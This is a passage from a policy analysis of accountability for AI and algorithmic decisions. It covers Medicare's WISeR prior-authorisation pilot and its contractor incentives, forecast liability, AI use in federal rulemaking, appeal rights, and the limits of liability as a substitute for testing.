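Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. It generally pays doctors for each service, which can encourage unnecessary ones. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began a pilot of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and some nerve stimulators. Each state has one technology company that reviews requests for approval, and CMS invited the companies to use AI. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports that the pilot could affect 6.4 million people and will run through 2031.

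A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Either way, a licensed clinician must review a request before the company refuses it. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the companies' pay for each qualifying refusal of an advance request on average regional spending on the service. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. Terzo puts the company's share at up to 20% of the savings. Without the discount and the adjustment, a company could earn $1,000 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such stake, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

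CMS argues that its safeguards discourage wrong refusals. A company loses its payment if the doctor gets the refusal overturned by resubmitting the request or appealing. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service, and it pays for every extra review. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or remove a company from the pilot.

Much depends on the audits. Suppose each review costs the company $50, and it receives a valid request for the $5,000 procedure.

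| Company's choice | What the doctor does | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Treats the patient | −$50 |
| Refuses | Gives up | +$950 |
| Refuses | Resubmits once and wins | −$100 |

If the chance that the doctor gives up is g, refusing pays better than approving when

950g − 100(1 − g) > −50,

or when g is above about 5%. The cost of extra reviews is too small to offset the payment, so CMS has to find wrong refusals and penalise them heavily. It could instead pay a flat fee per review and a bonus for decisions that independent auditors judge correct, including approvals.

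Medicare has had this problem before. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that CMS once paid auditors a share of what they recovered, and the auditors refused so many claims that a large backlog of appeals built up.

### What the WISeR records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot. It published about 1,000 pages on 8 September (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*) and more than 800 further pages on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

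Terzo reports that the September records show two of the companies refused 5,944 requests in three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The refusal rate cannot be calculated without the total number of requests. In Texas, clinicians' review raised approvals from 62% to 84%, leaving a refusal rate of 16%.

The October records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes them:

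- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The company, Genzeon, was supposed to decide within three.
- In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- In Washington, Virtix Health had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
- In Ohio, Innovaccer's online portal was not working by an extended deadline of 5 February, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

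Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults had not affected clinical review. Most of these failures were administrative and could have happened without AI. Only the Washington letter suggests that a company may have been applying the coverage rules wrongly.

Patients also waited longer. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous", while officials said prior authorisation helps reduce fraud and contain costs. The CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

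The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) describes the disagreement over human review. CMS says licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. EFF asks whether they have enough time and authority to override the software. The rise in approvals after their review in Texas suggests they had some of both. Nonalgorithmic, which accepts much of the criticism of WISeR, credits CMS with checking the companies and keeping records that others could later obtain. But CMS did not publish its findings, and they were revealed only through a lawsuit.

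In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The House Appropriations Committee has twice approved a ban on funding the pilot. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that the first ban, approved in September 2025, did not reach the final law. The second, approved in June 2026, stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

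### Immunity and disclaimers for forecasts

In November 1980, a storm killed four lobster fishermen near Georges Bank, off Massachusetts. The National Weather Service had not predicted its strength, and a government buoy in the area had a broken wind sensor. A trial judge found the government negligent and awarded $1.25 million to families of the dead. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), an appeals court reversed the award.

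The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence but exempts "discretionary" functions, meaning choices that involve policy judgement. The appeals court called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". The judges would not second-guess choices about public resources, including how much to spend on buoys and how far to trust uncertain data.

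There is a good argument for this immunity. If courts made forecasters pay damages for missed storms but not for false alarms, forecasters would warn at very low probabilities, and people would stop listening. But immunity also left the families without compensation and removed the threat of damages as a reason for the agency to repair the next buoy.

The exemption does not cover a failure to follow a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine they said the government had licensed without first receiving required test data. By the same reasoning, if federal rules required a new AI weather model to pass a specific test on past extremes, an agency that skipped the test would have a weaker claim to immunity. An agency with only a general aim of checking its models keeps its discretion.

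Private forecasters do not share the government's immunity, so they rely on contracts to limit their liability. They commonly supply forecasts "as is", do not guarantee accuracy and cap damages at a small sum. A shipping company that pays for forecasts can negotiate better terms, but the user of a free app cannot. People who never agreed to any terms may still have no claim. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel* (1999), relatives of a man who drowned on a fishing trip sued over a forecast, and a federal court in Florida ruled that the broadcaster owed viewers no duty to forecast accurately. In their disputes with First Street over property scores, Nebraska and Florida avoid this difficulty by using consumer protection law, which lets them challenge the company's marketing.

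### Agency rules prepared with AI

When a US agency writes a rule, such as a pollution limit, it must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final choice. A court can overturn a rule if the agency did not consider the relevant evidence or answer significant objections. The agency then has to correct the rule, but it usually pays nothing to people the rule harmed.

SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify commenters as supporting or opposing a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents for similar work. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and it is generally impossible to trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

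The risk depends on how the agency uses the output. Suppose 20,000 people comment, and one engineer points out that a proposed filter fails in cold weather. The software may label that comment "opposes" and add it to 11,000 others. The tally would be accurate, but if no official read the comment, the agency could lose in court for failing to answer it. Software that groups duplicate letters so that staff can read every distinct argument is much less risky.

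AI that supplies the evidence or drafts the text is riskier. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical models, but in 1994 a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic air pollution model for an industrial chemical because the agency had not shown that the model suited the chemical's behavior. An agency that relied on a machine-learning model would also have to show that the model suited its use, and could best do so with validation results for the conditions that the rule covers. Officials also have to check an AI-drafted explanation line by line, since a false citation would undermine the reasons that the court reviews.

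### Notice, reasons, correction and appeal

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know that it was made, why, how to correct wrong facts, and who can change the result. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless. Arkansas courts blocked the home care algorithm because the state had not given proper notice of the change. In Arizona, a patient refused under WISeR could not contest the refusal while Zyter was sending no letters, and a doctor in Washington who received a blank letter had nothing to respond to.

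Under WISeR, correcting a request is easier than appealing a decision. A doctor can resubmit with a missing scan at no risk, but DLA Piper notes that a formal appeal is available only after the doctor has performed the service and submitted a claim. CMS can accurately say that all the usual appeal rights remain, but a surgeon would have to risk the full cost of an operation to use them. National Law Review reports that doctors with a good record may later receive a "gold card" exempting them from review, though the process would stay the same for other doctors.

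Brazil's rural credit rule gives landowners clearer grounds to argue against, because the PRODES record shows where and when the clearing happened.

An appeal usually corrects only one case. If a patient in Arkansas had won back hours of care because the program handled cerebral palsy wrongly, hundreds of others would still have had the wrong number of hours. An institution that upholds an appeal should therefore check whether the same error affected other people, and tell those who were affected.

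The right to contest also does little for people whom a platform overlooks. Nobody was notified when the cost-based health score placed a sick patient below the threshold, and a family that receives no flood warning has no decision to appeal. Finding these people requires an institution that looks for missed cases.

### Whether liability can replace testing

Some opponents of prior approval argue that developers will test their products properly if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Courts would then need to act only when something goes wrong, and useful products would reach people sooner. For this to work, victims have to notice the harm, trace it to the platform, sue, win and collect.

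If a $2 million test would prevent 100 injuries costing $100,000 each, a developer that had to compensate every victim would save $8 million by running it. If fewer than 20% of the victims recovered their losses, skipping the test would be cheaper. In a 1991 study of New York hospitals, Russell Localio and colleagues identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom only eight had filed a malpractice claim. At that rate, the developer would expect to pay less than $300,000 even if every claim succeeded.

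Rare disasters also weaken the incentive, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company with $20 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm creates an expected loss of $10 million a year, but its own expected loss is only $200,000. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that might have to pay the rest could insist on tests.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when harm is spread across many patients. In the earlier example, a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 45%, so it misses 55 of every 100 cases instead of 40. Nobody can tell which 15 of the 55 patients were missed because of the decline. Each has a 27% chance (15/55) of being one of them, but courts usually require proof that the fault more likely than not caused the injury. All 55 could lose their claims, although the decline certainly affected 15 of them. Some American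 states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, which reduces this problem but does not help people who never learn that the model got worse.

Liability works better when a fault is obvious, the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can pay, as when a device delivers ten times the intended dose of insulin. It can also cover failures that no test anticipated and force the disclosure of information, as the nH Predict case did. But it comes too late for a patient who has died, and courts depend on evidence collected beforehand. Without stored scores and a comparison with the hospital's own patients, nobody could prove in court that the sepsis model's sensitivity had fallen.
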